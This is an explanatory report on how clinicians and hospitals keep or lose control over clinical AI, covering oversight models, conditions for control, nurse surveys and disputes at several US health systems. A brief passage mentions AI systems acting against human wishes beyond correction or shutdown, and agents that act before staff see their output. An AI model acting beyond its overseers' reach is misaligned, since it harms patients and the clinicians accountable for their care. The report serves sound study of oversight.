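# Loss of human control over medical AI systems: complaints, causes and institutional safeguards

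## What it means to control a clinical AI system

A clinical AI system is software that uses a learned or rule-based model to inform, trigger or carry out a step in patient care. Hospitals use such software to flag bleeding on scans, warn of drug interactions, adjust insulin doses and answer patients' messages. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists remain accountable for the resulting care, but some report that they cannot refuse or correct what the software does. In medicine, loss of control means that the responsible clinicians or hospital cannot understand, refuse, correct or stop what an AI system does in time to affect the patient's care.

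The form that control can take depends on how much the software does by itself.

### Three kinds of system

Decision support gives an alert, score or recommendation and leaves the action to a person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the images, and may find a bleed the tool missed, before deciding what to do.

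A closed-loop device measures a body variable and automatically adjusts treatment. A common example is automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. A sensor reads glucose, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump changes the background dose of insulin, often while the wearer sleeps. The wearer still enters meals and can suspend the automation. Most people manage these devices themselves at home, but when a wearer goes into hospital, ward staff become responsible for a dose that the algorithm keeps recalculating.

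An AI agent plans and carries out several steps, such as sending messages or preparing orders, without a person approving each one. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, describes inbox tools that route patients' messages, draft replies and in some configurations send them. Other agents submit requests for an insurer's approval without a clinician looking at the case, so any mistake reaches an outside system before hospital staff see it. Agents are also starting to handle prescriptions. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in Utah in which an agent processes renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

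A product can change from one kind to another without any change to its model. The CT tool is decision support while it only shows a score. If the hospital lets a high score reorder the radiologists' worklist, part of the tool's output takes effect without anyone's decision. Work pressure can have the same result if it leads staff to act on scores without reviewing them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) classes a diagnostic tool as semi-autonomous when staff may act on its output without a mandatory review. Hospitals should therefore classify a system by what it does on their wards, whatever the sales literature calls it.

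### In the loop and on the loop

Policies on medical AI usually describe control by where a person stands in the process. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two arrangements differ in what would happen if the person left the room. An order that needs a pharmacist's signature would not take effect, so the pharmacist is in the loop, however routine signing has become. An insulin pump would keep adjusting the background dose, so the nurse is on the loop. One person can hold both positions with the same device, since the pump's meal doses wait for someone to enter them.

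A person's control over the system depends as much on when they act as on their position relative to the loop. Baum and Laux count three ways of being on the loop: watching in real time, reviewing logs periodically, and setting limits before the system runs. Only the person watching in real time can change a decision in progress. Sources use the term differently, which can mislead a hospital reading a contract. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* applies "human on the loop" to someone who reads a log after the agent has acted. Under the definition above, that person is not on the loop for a message that a patient has already received.

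Both arrangements work less well for AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that handles dozens of pieces of correspondence an hour. If its owner has to approve every step, there is little point in having the agent, but an owner who looks only at overall patterns will notice too late when harm builds up over many small actions. The paper proposes that people write down rules, values and conditions for handing tasks back to a human beforehand, then inspect what the agent did and revise the limits for the next round. For example, an inbox agent might be allowed to confirm appointments but required to pass any mention of chest pain to a nurse at once. The proposal is philosophical and is meant to supplement live intervention, not replace it.

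LaRocco and colleagues apply a similar idea to prescribing, arguing that the agent should stop and refer the case to a clinician whenever its confidence is low. Most of the 136 US prescribers they surveyed would not permit autonomous prescribing without such a mechanism. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in it, which is that whether a clinician sees the case depends on the agent's own estimate of its confidence, and language models tend to be overconfident. They therefore insist on calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence has to match how often it is right. They also accept that an agent with all their safeguards would look much like closely supervised decision support.

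### Five conditions

A position in or on the loop does not amount to control. A clinician who approves an AI-generated order in under five seconds is technically in the loop, as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out, but exercises no real oversight. A usable definition has to cover what the person knows and can do. Clinicians or a hospital control a clinical AI system when five conditions hold together:

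- Information: staff know that the system is acting and on what basis.
- Ability: they have the skill and the time to judge it.
- Authority: they have permission to disagree without penalty.
- Means: they have a working way to refuse or stop it.
- Effect: the refusal changes what happens and leaves the patient safe.

Control is lost when any one of these fails. A working off switch does not help a nurse if no display shows that the pump has changed the dose.

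The conditions for control must hold for a particular person or institution. If a hospital's IT department can disable an alert but the night nurse cannot even dismiss it, the hospital has control and the nurse does not. A useful complaint therefore specifies whose control failed and when.

An override is a clinician's decision that goes against an AI output and takes effect in the patient's care. A doctor who clicks "disagree" has not overridden the output if the order still goes through. A justified override is one that later review finds was right for the patient. Override data are the records of when clinicians followed or departed from AI outputs. A pause suspends the whole system temporarily, while a shutdown takes it out of use until the hospital formally approves it again. Fallback mode is the state that a device or workflow enters when its automatic function stops.

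### How published accounts compare

Medicine has no agreed standard for checking this list. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed 42 health-related texts that used the phrase "meaningful human control". Twenty-eight of them gave it only one or two paragraphs, and the review concluded that no robust concept existed for health. Its search ended in September 2021, so it missed later work on oversight.

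The closest match in that later work is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which reasons from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. It holds that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know of the risk and the action (epistemic access), they can decide on the action and follow it through (self-control), and they want to do so (fitting intentions). Gaube and colleagues turned these requirements into practical questions about monitoring and intervening.

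| Condition of control | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access | Relevant signals are available and staff can detect them |
| Ability | Epistemic access, self-control | Staff interpret the signals correctly and have the skill to act |
| Authority | Part of causal power | Staff have permission to intervene |
| Means | Causal power | An intervention is available |
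| Effect | Causal power over the risk | The intervention addresses the risk |
| No counterpart | Fitting intentions | Willingness to act |

The five conditions deliberately leave out intentions. A doctor who could stop a faulty system but does not care to is a serious problem, but it is a problem of conduct and needs a different remedy from repairing a button or changing a rule. Authority, however, should be a separate condition in hospitals. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who must file a report after every override may hold back when they doubt they can explain their decision. In such a case, the reporting requirement is the obstacle, even though the button works and the person knows how to use it.

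Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions of moral responsibility. On their account, a clinician who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for failing to stop the system, whatever the policy document says. They warn against reading this as a statement of law. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of control when people carry responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues took a similar view of hypothetical cases of harm. They assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals, and accepted more themselves when the agent had referred the case for their review. Prescribers have an obvious interest in that answer, but it does show what division of responsibility they would consider fair.

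The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it. One of them, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. The paper illustrates a failure to respond to the facts with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier did well on its usual photographs but would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A clinical parallel would be a deterioration score that keeps calling the resuscitation team to a dying patient who has chosen comfort care, because it responds correctly to blood pressure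 but not at all to the patient's choice.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and be able to properly answer for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who finds the aircraft's automation blocking a manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision. Responsibility may trace to the pilot's failure to check the system beforehand or, if the pilot had no fair chance to discover the problem, to the designers or inspectors. In a hospital, the same reasoning traces responsibility from the nurse at the pump to whoever chose its settings. Baum, Kiener and colleagues go further for AI agents, holding that the people who set an agent's limits must answer for what it does even if they are not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions.

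A system can satisfy both tracking and tracing even when the person at the bedside has no say. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or others along the chain. A compulsory rule that a hospital committee wrote with care could pass their test, but a nurse who cannot depart from it would still have lost control under the five conditions. The five conditions are therefore better suited to assessing a complaint from a ward, though the philosophical account is more useful for determining whether anyone governs the system.

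### Four test cases

Suppose that a hospital's software detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more reliably than its doctors do, and automatically orders antibiotics when a patient's score is high. If nobody on the ward can cancel the order, means and effect are missing, so the ward has lost control even if every patient so far has benefited. One objection is that overruling a more reliable system will do harm on average. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) accept part of this objection in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*. They want a ban on forced automation, but they regard unjustified refusal of a tool that demonstrably reduces error as a professional failure. Some authors in the review by Hille and colleagues would even give up human control of surgical robots in certain emergencies, for the patient's benefit. A hospital could make that choice openly, but under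 the definition it would still have lost control, whether or not the choice was wise. Accuracy figures cannot show that control exists. Brown and Yamoah make this point about Zambia, where an AI system matched radiologists at reading chest X-rays but patients had no formal way to ask for a human check.

Clinicians still control a drug-interaction alert that is usually wrong if they can dismiss it with one click. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These rates do not measure how many overrides were justified, and a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may dismiss one that matters. Frequent wrong alerts are a quality problem for the hospital to take up with the supplier. They become a control problem only if they grow so numerous that staff no longer have time to judge them.

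A clinician who is allowed to refuse but has only twenty seconds to decide is a harder case, because the time needed depends on the decision. Twenty seconds is enough to notice a duplicate order for paracetamol, but not to check a chemotherapy dose against kidney function and earlier treatment. Sterz and colleagues count reflexively hitting a factory robot's stop button as a real decision, because the danger and the remedy are both obvious. They also warn that a few seconds may not be enough to understand a less obvious warning. The ability condition therefore fails when the clinician has less time than a competent colleague would need for that particular judgement, even if the clinician is formally allowed to refuse.

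Finally, a stop button can work and still leave the patient without treatment. Suppose a nurse distrusts an insulin pump and suspends it, but no one on the ward has an order to give insulin by injection. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to work, such as a dead button, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. The pump's button is real in their sense, but it fails the effect condition because it exchanges one risk for another. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup with just enough function to land every aircraft. A treatment device likewise needs a safe fallback mode before its stop button can give anyone control.

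### Error, reliance and runaway AI

Errors and loss of control can each occur without the other. A radiologist who has time, reads the scan, agrees with the system's wrong score and misses a bleed has made an error even though all five conditions for control were met. The result is a safety event, meaning an act, omission or failure that harmed a patient or could have; a safety event that did no harm is a near miss. Conversely, an agent may send a patient a correct message without the responsible doctor's knowledge. This is a loss of control because the information condition failed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the doctor's surprise as a safety event in itself, but under the narrower definition used here, it counts as one only if the message could have caused harm.

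A doctor who knows a tool's record and chooses to rely on it has exercised control and answers for the result. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose the method. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, makes such cases harder to judge, because a habit of agreeing can look like a decision to agree. One useful test is whether an attentive colleague in the same position could have checked the output and refused it. If so, the clinician had control and did not use it. If the workload would have prevented anyone from checking, the ability condition was not met and the fault lies with how the work was arranged.

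Writers on AI safety also use "loss of control" for a much larger danger, in which AI systems act against human wishes and no person or institution can correct them or shut them down. In clinical settings, a nurse can lose control even to a simple alert rule that uses no machine learning, if the hospital has disabled the cancel button. The hospital can restore that control by changing a setting.

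## What clinicians complain about

Most public complaints about loss of control to clinical AI come from American nurses and their unions. The evidence consists of surveys, press reports of a few disputes, and statements by union representatives. Nearly all of it is clinicians' own accounts of what happened, and employers contest much of it. Surveys of doctors about AI have mainly covered use, trust and training.

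### The 2024 survey of union nurses

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024 and received over 2,300 responses. The survey is still the main source of figures on whether nurses can change what AI produces. Each percentage applies to a different group of respondents.

| Nurses the figure covers | What they reported | Share |
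|---|---|---|
| Those whose employer used algorithms to rate acuity, meaning how ill a patient is and how much nursing they need (half of respondents) | Their own assessment did not match the computer's | 69% |
| Those whose shift hand-offs a computer generated with the help of AI (about 12% of respondents) | The hand-off did not match their own assessment | 48% |
| Those in facilities with devices that capture images or sounds from patients | They could not change AI-generated assessments, such as pain scores | 29% |
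| Those in facilities that score a patient's likely outcome, risk of complications or progress towards discharge | They could not modify the score to reflect their judgement | 40% |

These results do not show that most nurses cannot override AI, as some later articles claimed. Both figures on changing AI output are below half, and each covers only nurses whose workplace had the technology. The union's press release does not give the size of those two groups. If half of the respondents worked with outcome scores, for example, 40% of them would be a fifth of the whole sample. Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research firm, stated which nurses each percentage covered. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reported the 69% result as two-thirds of all the nurses surveyed. The correct share is about a third, because only half had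 an employer that used acuity algorithms.

The acuity and hand-off figures measure disagreement, and a nurse who disagrees with a score may still be free to ignore it. The figures of 29% and 40% come closer to measuring loss of control, but a nurse who cannot edit a score may still be able to override it. A hospital may have good reason to lock a score, since an edited one would no longer show what the algorithm calculated. The nurse keeps control if she can record her disagreement and treat the patient accordingly, but not if the locked score automatically determines something, such as how many nurses the ward gets.

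Cathy Kennedy, a vice president of the union who works at Kaiser Permanente, described that second situation. In her account, the algorithm understates how ill patients are, so the ward gets too few nurses. Those nurses then fall behind on the records the algorithm uses to calculate the next score.

The union polled its own members, and its president called for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare in the same press release. The release gives no response rate, and members with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The percentages therefore probably overstate how common these problems were among American nurses in 2024, though by an unknown amount. The questions about editing a score concern how the software works, so the answers depend less on opinion than those to the question on trust, where 60% disagreed that their employer would put patient safety first when introducing AI.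 Still, some nurses may have called a score locked because nobody had shown them how to change it.

### What later surveys add

No later survey appears to have repeated the union's questions about changing AI output. Newer surveys mostly measure how widely AI is used and what staff think of it.

The best sample of nurses comes from Massachusetts, where Beacon Research surveyed 484 registered nurses in March 2026 for the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2026), a union. According to the association, Beacon selected the nurses at random through the state's nursing board, and 53% did not belong to the union. In the survey, 38% reported using AI in their facilities, up from 18% a year earlier (Worcester Business Journal, *Nursing survey calls attention to care quality, safety, AI concerns*).

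Estimates of how many nurses use AI depend heavily on the question and the sample. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 25% of nurses in a 2026 survey by the nursing website Nurse.org had personally used AI at work in the past 30 days. The recruitment company Incredible Health put use at 44% among 2,240 US nurses, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*. Many of those nurses meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 13% mentioned clinical decision support. If an algorithm scores patients in the background, their nurse might answer "no" to both surveys and still have a complaint about control.

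Many nurses may be poorly prepared to judge AI output. In Nurse.org's survey, 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. Only 19% of nurses believed that nurses had meaningful input into the choice of tools, while 40% believed they had none and the rest were unsure. Among nurses who used AI, 53% trusted it to support safe care, compared with 12% of those who did not use it. Experience with AI may reassure nurses, or nurses who already trust it may be more likely to use it.

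Doctors sound more favourable. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. About three-quarters thought AI tools had an advantage for patient care. When asked about adopting AI in their own practice, 55% wanted to be consulted and another 30% wanted to be responsible for the decision. Those answers show that physicians want influence before a tool is introduced. The association published no figure for how many can refuse a tool's output once it is in use. Physicians also had different tools in mind. Their most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. A doctor can close an unhelpful summary, but a nurse may have to respond to an alert.

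In the same survey, 88% of physicians had at least mild concern that AI would erode clinical skills, and 28% were somewhat or very concerned about their own. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians expect loss of skill to be among the greatest risks of relying on AI too much. Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in the debate. These figures all measure concern about future loss of skill, not how many clinicians have already lost skills.

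Online posts show which concerns people raise without being asked. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected posts from 14 medical communities on Reddit between January 2020 and March 2026 and found 6,514 that raised a security, privacy or trust concern about healthcare AI. Human oversight was the most frequent topic, at 31.6%, followed by safety at just under 30%. Personal identifying information came up in only 1.7%. These are shares of posts that already expressed a concern, so they do not show how common such concerns are. The posters were self-selected and include patients and students as well as clinicians.

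None of these surveys measures how often control fails, which would require counting AI outputs, attempts to refuse them, and how many of those attempts failed. A nurse who reports that she cannot change a score may have wanted to do so once or every day. The surveys also do not establish whether the clinicians who disagreed with the software were right. A hospital could work out both from its override data and a review of patients' records.

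### Sensor alerts at UC Davis

Individual disputes give more detail about what staff could and could not do. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced a chest sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit to continuously track patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story mainly through Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years and a representative of the California Nurses Association.

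Beebe complained mainly that the alerts were vague. They flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and she often found nothing when she followed them up. Before the launch, she had asked managers how the device would work on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond, and received few clear answers. Managers suggested the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke, and that the sensor could not pick up earlier signs such as slurred speech or difficulty rousing the patient.

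The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year because, according to Beebe, nurses were noticing the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device detected it. UC Davis Health said it had piloted the sensor alongside existing monitors and chose not to adopt it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over those monitors.

The hospital's statement supports Beebe's view of the device's quality, but it does not show that nurses had lost control of care. The published account mentions no nurse who had to treat a patient against her judgement because of a BioButton alert. The information condition failed, however, because nurses could not tell what had set off an alert. They also lost time to false leads. The hospital kept control throughout because it could evaluate and remove the device.

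### Scheduling at HCA

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the US, developed a scheduling tool called Timpani with the software company Palantir and has introduced it at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. An investigation by the magazine *Wired* gives the fullest account of the complaints, and Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises it.

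Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, told *Wired* that she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time. Five nurses at other locations made similar complaints. They alleged that Timpani regularly scheduled too few nurses, or too few experienced ones. Retzloff said that on recent shifts all four of her colleagues were junior, and she delayed care for the sickest patients while she guided the others through milder cases.

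Nurses also complain about who can correct their schedules. They told *Wired* that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules. Now staff must send problem shifts to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the staff involved. Retzloff and Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, estimated that when the team refuses an appeal, attempts to swap the shift succeed about half the time.

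HCA replied that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, and it denied that the tool exists to cut staffing at patients' expense. One of its executives wrote in July 2026 that over 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience. The company's statement and the nurses' account could both be true if the leaders with the final say work in Nashville. HCA would then still control next week's schedule, but a ward manager who saw a dangerous gap in it would have lost the power to change it.

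HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses for 1% of the days they ask to have off, on average. Barker says that within a year essentially every nurse at one facility had to work such a day. Both claims could be true. At a rate of 1%, a nurse who asks for 100 days off in a year would have to work one of them, and some hospitals may do worse than the average.

Both nurses *Wired* quoted at length are leaders in National Nurses United, which represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses. About 500 nurses at Barker's centre have a grievance against HCA through their union, which is probably going to arbitration. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July 2026. She alleges that HCA fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and that it routinely deleted the data needed to audit the tool. HCA had not yet responded in court when *Wired* published. If HCA did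 delete the data, it destroyed the best evidence for settling the dispute, including any that would favour the company.

The dispute has since widened. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that HCA nurses from across the country would protest in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

Timpani also features in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. The report opens with a nurse called Susan, who arrives for a night shift she had asked not to work. All week she has found nobody on the staff who can override the scheduling system. During the night she answers an alert from a virtual nurse whose name she never learns and corrects AI-written summaries of patients' charts. Wells and Park state that Susan is fictional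 and that her day is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her shift can't be investigated or cited as an actual incident.

The report is useful for its inventory of tools, which Wells and Park built from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined with feedback from a workshop. These methods can identify kinds of problems, but not how common each one is. The report also cites the 2024 union survey and reporting in *Scientific American*, so it does not fully corroborate the earlier evidence. Some of the testimony is new, though. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses who took part said the scheduling program had made them work six shifts in a row.

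### Alerts and call scoring at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a health system with over 9 million members in California, has faced complaints about AI on its wards and in its call centres. The ward complaints are about software that looks for patients who are getting worse. One such program, Advance Alert Monitor, analyses health records at 21 hospitals in Northern California, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI*. Nurses told KQED in 2024 that it gave inaccurate alarms and missed some patients who were rapidly getting worse. Kaiser says it saves about 500 lives a year.

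Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to assess every alert, which took them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its monitoring tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously.

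Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, and a system that is right about an emergency half the time might still be well worth having. The stronger part of the complaint is that nurses must respond to every alert, so they can't choose which patient to see first. Kaiser's reply covers the treatment decision, but the nurse has already left the other patient by the time that decision is made.

In the call centres, nurses advise patients by telephone and decide how urgently they need care. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticised them or called them into performance meetings over calls longer than 15 minutes, and that call length counted towards their monthly scores. One nurse said that fear of a lower score led her to cut short a call with a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. Nurses also reported that the time between calls, which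 they used to finish their notes, had fallen from about ten minutes to 30 seconds or less at busy times.

Kaiser denied part of this, saying it does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce limits on call length. The nurses' monthly score sheets could show who is right, but they are not public. Some of the nurses spoke anonymously, and several of those who gave their names were union representatives. The union was about to negotiate a new contract, and AI was likely to be an issue. The Almanac reported that nurses later called pickets at 22 Kaiser facilities over staffing and a role in decisions about AI.

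Neither the nurses' accounts nor complaints to the regulator show whether patients were harmed. The nurses lose contact with callers once they hang up, so they don't know what happened next. In 2024 the news organisation CalMatters asked California's health plan regulator for records and found no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times. Patients would seldom know that a time target had shortened their call, so the absence of complaints is only weak evidence that they weren't harmed.

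From summer to November 2024, Kaiser also tested an AI tool that rated empathy and tone of voice in calls. One nurse said its grades were often wrong. Nurses petitioned against it, and union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tool.

The most direct complaint about control in *The Markup*'s account comes from Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, who reported seeing colleagues receive lower performance scores when they went against software recommendations based on their professional opinion. If that is accurate, Kaiser's nurses can reject the software's recommendations but are penalized for it, so the authority condition fails.

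### Which complaints are about control

Sorted by the five conditions, the complaints are uneven in both number and quality.

| Condition | Complaint | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | BioButton alerts did not specify what was wrong; automated hand-offs left out facts such as a Covid-19 infection | Named nurses in Scientific American and the National Nurses United press release |
| Ability | Too little training to judge AI output; too little time between calls or alerts | *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* for training; individual nurses for time |
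| Authority | Lower scores for going against software; a duty to assess every alert | One nurse for each, both at Kaiser |
| Means | No way to change an AI-generated score or assessment | The 29% and 40% in the National Nurses United survey |
| Effect | Acuity scores determine staffing even when nurses disagree with them | A union officer's account |

The evidence is weakest for the effect condition. None of these disputes includes a documented case in which a clinician refused an AI output and the treatment went ahead anyway. Even in the sepsis case that *Scientific American* describes, where a protocol turned an alert into an order, the nurse refused and a doctor changed the treatment. Such failures may still occur without journalists hearing of them, particularly where staff have stopped objecting.

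Complaints about AI agents are also scarce. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent called Sofiya calls patients before a heart procedure, and the unit's director credits it with saving over 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. This complaint is about workload, but it is also about control if the checks come too late to correct what Sofiya told a patient.

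Many of the other grievances would remain even if every clinician could override every AI output. Timpani allocates shifts rather than recommending treatment, so the dispute at HCA is mainly about staffing and working hours. The objection to rating nurses' tone of voice is about surveillance. The complaint at the Montefiore hospital system in New York is about jobs. About a dozen nurses there say that software replaced them in breach of their contract, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*.

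A complaint about staffing or surveillance can still include a complaint about control. If a schedule leaves only one experienced nurse on a ward, she may have no time to check the AI outputs, and the ability condition fails. Call monitoring can similarly interfere with clinicians' judgement. Vue recalled losing points for repeating advice to a caller whose unusual symptoms she thought might come from the heart. A hospital that filed her complaint only under performance management would overlook the risk to the caller.

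## How hospital rules turn an alert into an order

A sepsis alert is decision support on paper, because the software only calculates a score and shows a warning. Some nurses nevertheless experience it as an order. The compulsion comes from the hospital's own rules, which can build up in five steps:

1. A model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record, and the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen.
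2. The record system shows an alert to a nurse or doctor.
3. A hospital protocol attaches tasks to the alert, such as taking blood, giving fluids or starting antibiotics, often within a time limit.
4. A supervisor, such as the charge nurse who runs the shift, tells staff to carry out the tasks.
5. A nurse who wants to do something else must get a doctor's agreement, or risks discipline if she turns out to be wrong.

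The model plays no part after the second step, so a hospital can create the same pressure without any AI. Chen, Fawcett and colleagues found in *Nursing management decisions in fever* that ward routine and the Sepsis Six, a set of urgent tasks for suspected sepsis, shaped how nurses treated fever, and that good evidence did not always support the treatment. Software can also enforce the fifth step. In *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2024) describe "hard-stop" alerts, some of which let a user continue only after a third party, such as a senior doctor, overrides them.

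### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis while he was still listening to the ambulance crew's report. According to Scientific American, the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

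Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid, and he warned that a large dose of it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

*As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an earlier article in the Indianapolis Business Journal, reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor intervened, and does not mention dopamine. She may have had fluids and dopamine. According to the two articles, she did not get the large, fast dose, but both rely on Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that they could not comment on a specific case, and that the hospital sees AI as one of many tools that support,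 but do not supersede, its staff's judgement.

Neither article says whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right and the order still dangerous, in which case a more accurate model would not have helped. She needed an exception to the standard treatment, and the charge nurse did not allow one. Hart prevailed partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown and gives no date for the event, so nobody can judge this case by a particular product's published accuracy figures.

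### Melissa Beebe and the blood test

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who objected to the BioButton sensor, followed an alert that flagged one of her cancer patients for sepsis, although she thought it was wrong. She was sure the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article in which Beebe said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once a patient was flagged. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

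UC Davis disputed her description of the rules. According to the hospital, an algorithm only gives staff a place to begin their assessment, and it advises nurses to draw blood when the sepsis alert fires but does not oblige them to. It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

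One negative result does not show that the test was a mistake, since doctors order such tests when they are unsure. Cancer also makes the question harder for nurses and software. According to MDLinx's *AACR 2026* (2026), infection, the cancer itself and the side effects of treatment can look similar, which makes alerts less specific. Beebe's complaint that she could not find out why the alert had fired is stronger, because without the reason she could not check whether the algorithm had mistaken signs of leukaemia for infection.

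### Why written permission may not feel like permission

Beebe and UC Davis both say that a nurse who wants to skip the test should speak to a doctor, though the hospital calls this using clinical judgement and Beebe calls it needing approval. Either way, the nurse can draw blood without asking anyone, but to skip the test she has to reach a doctor and make her case.

The nurse also risks more by overriding an alert than by following it. Suppose she is 90% sure that an alert is false. If she follows the protocol and the alert is false, the patient gets an unnecessary blood test and nobody asks her why. If she skips the test and the alert is right, a patient with sepsis goes untreated because of her decision. She may therefore comply every time, even in a hospital that has never disciplined anyone for an override, so the lack of disciplinary cases would not prove that nurses feel free to refuse.

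UC Davis's exception also leaves room for doubt. A manager who regards the protocol as the standard of care could see any departure from it as a breach, and a nurse can't know in advance how a manager will judge her decision. Wells and Park report that hospitals often don't tell nurses who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Nurses could rely on a policy more easily if it named departures that carry no penalty, such as waiting for a doctor to see a dialysis patient before giving a large dose of fluid.

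Supervisors can overrule a written policy that lets clinicians use their own judgement. St. Rose's stated view of AI would have allowed Hart to use his, but the person in charge of his shift told him he could not. Some clinicians told the *Journal* that administrators pressed them to defer to algorithms. In a union survey reported in the same article, some nurses said AI had prompted them to act in ways they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those nurses, 34% said they needed permission to override it.

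Some staff welcome the pressure. A nurse in an English hospital told Lazzarino and colleagues that junior staff "cannot ignore" a sepsis alert, and thought this was useful because it supported them in asking for help. All 22 nurses and consultants in the study saw alerts as support for their own judgement, not a substitute for it. However, local research partners chose whom to invite, and the participants averaged 11 years' experience, so the study is weaker evidence of how new nurses feel when an alert looks wrong.

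### False alarms in the 2021 Michigan evaluation

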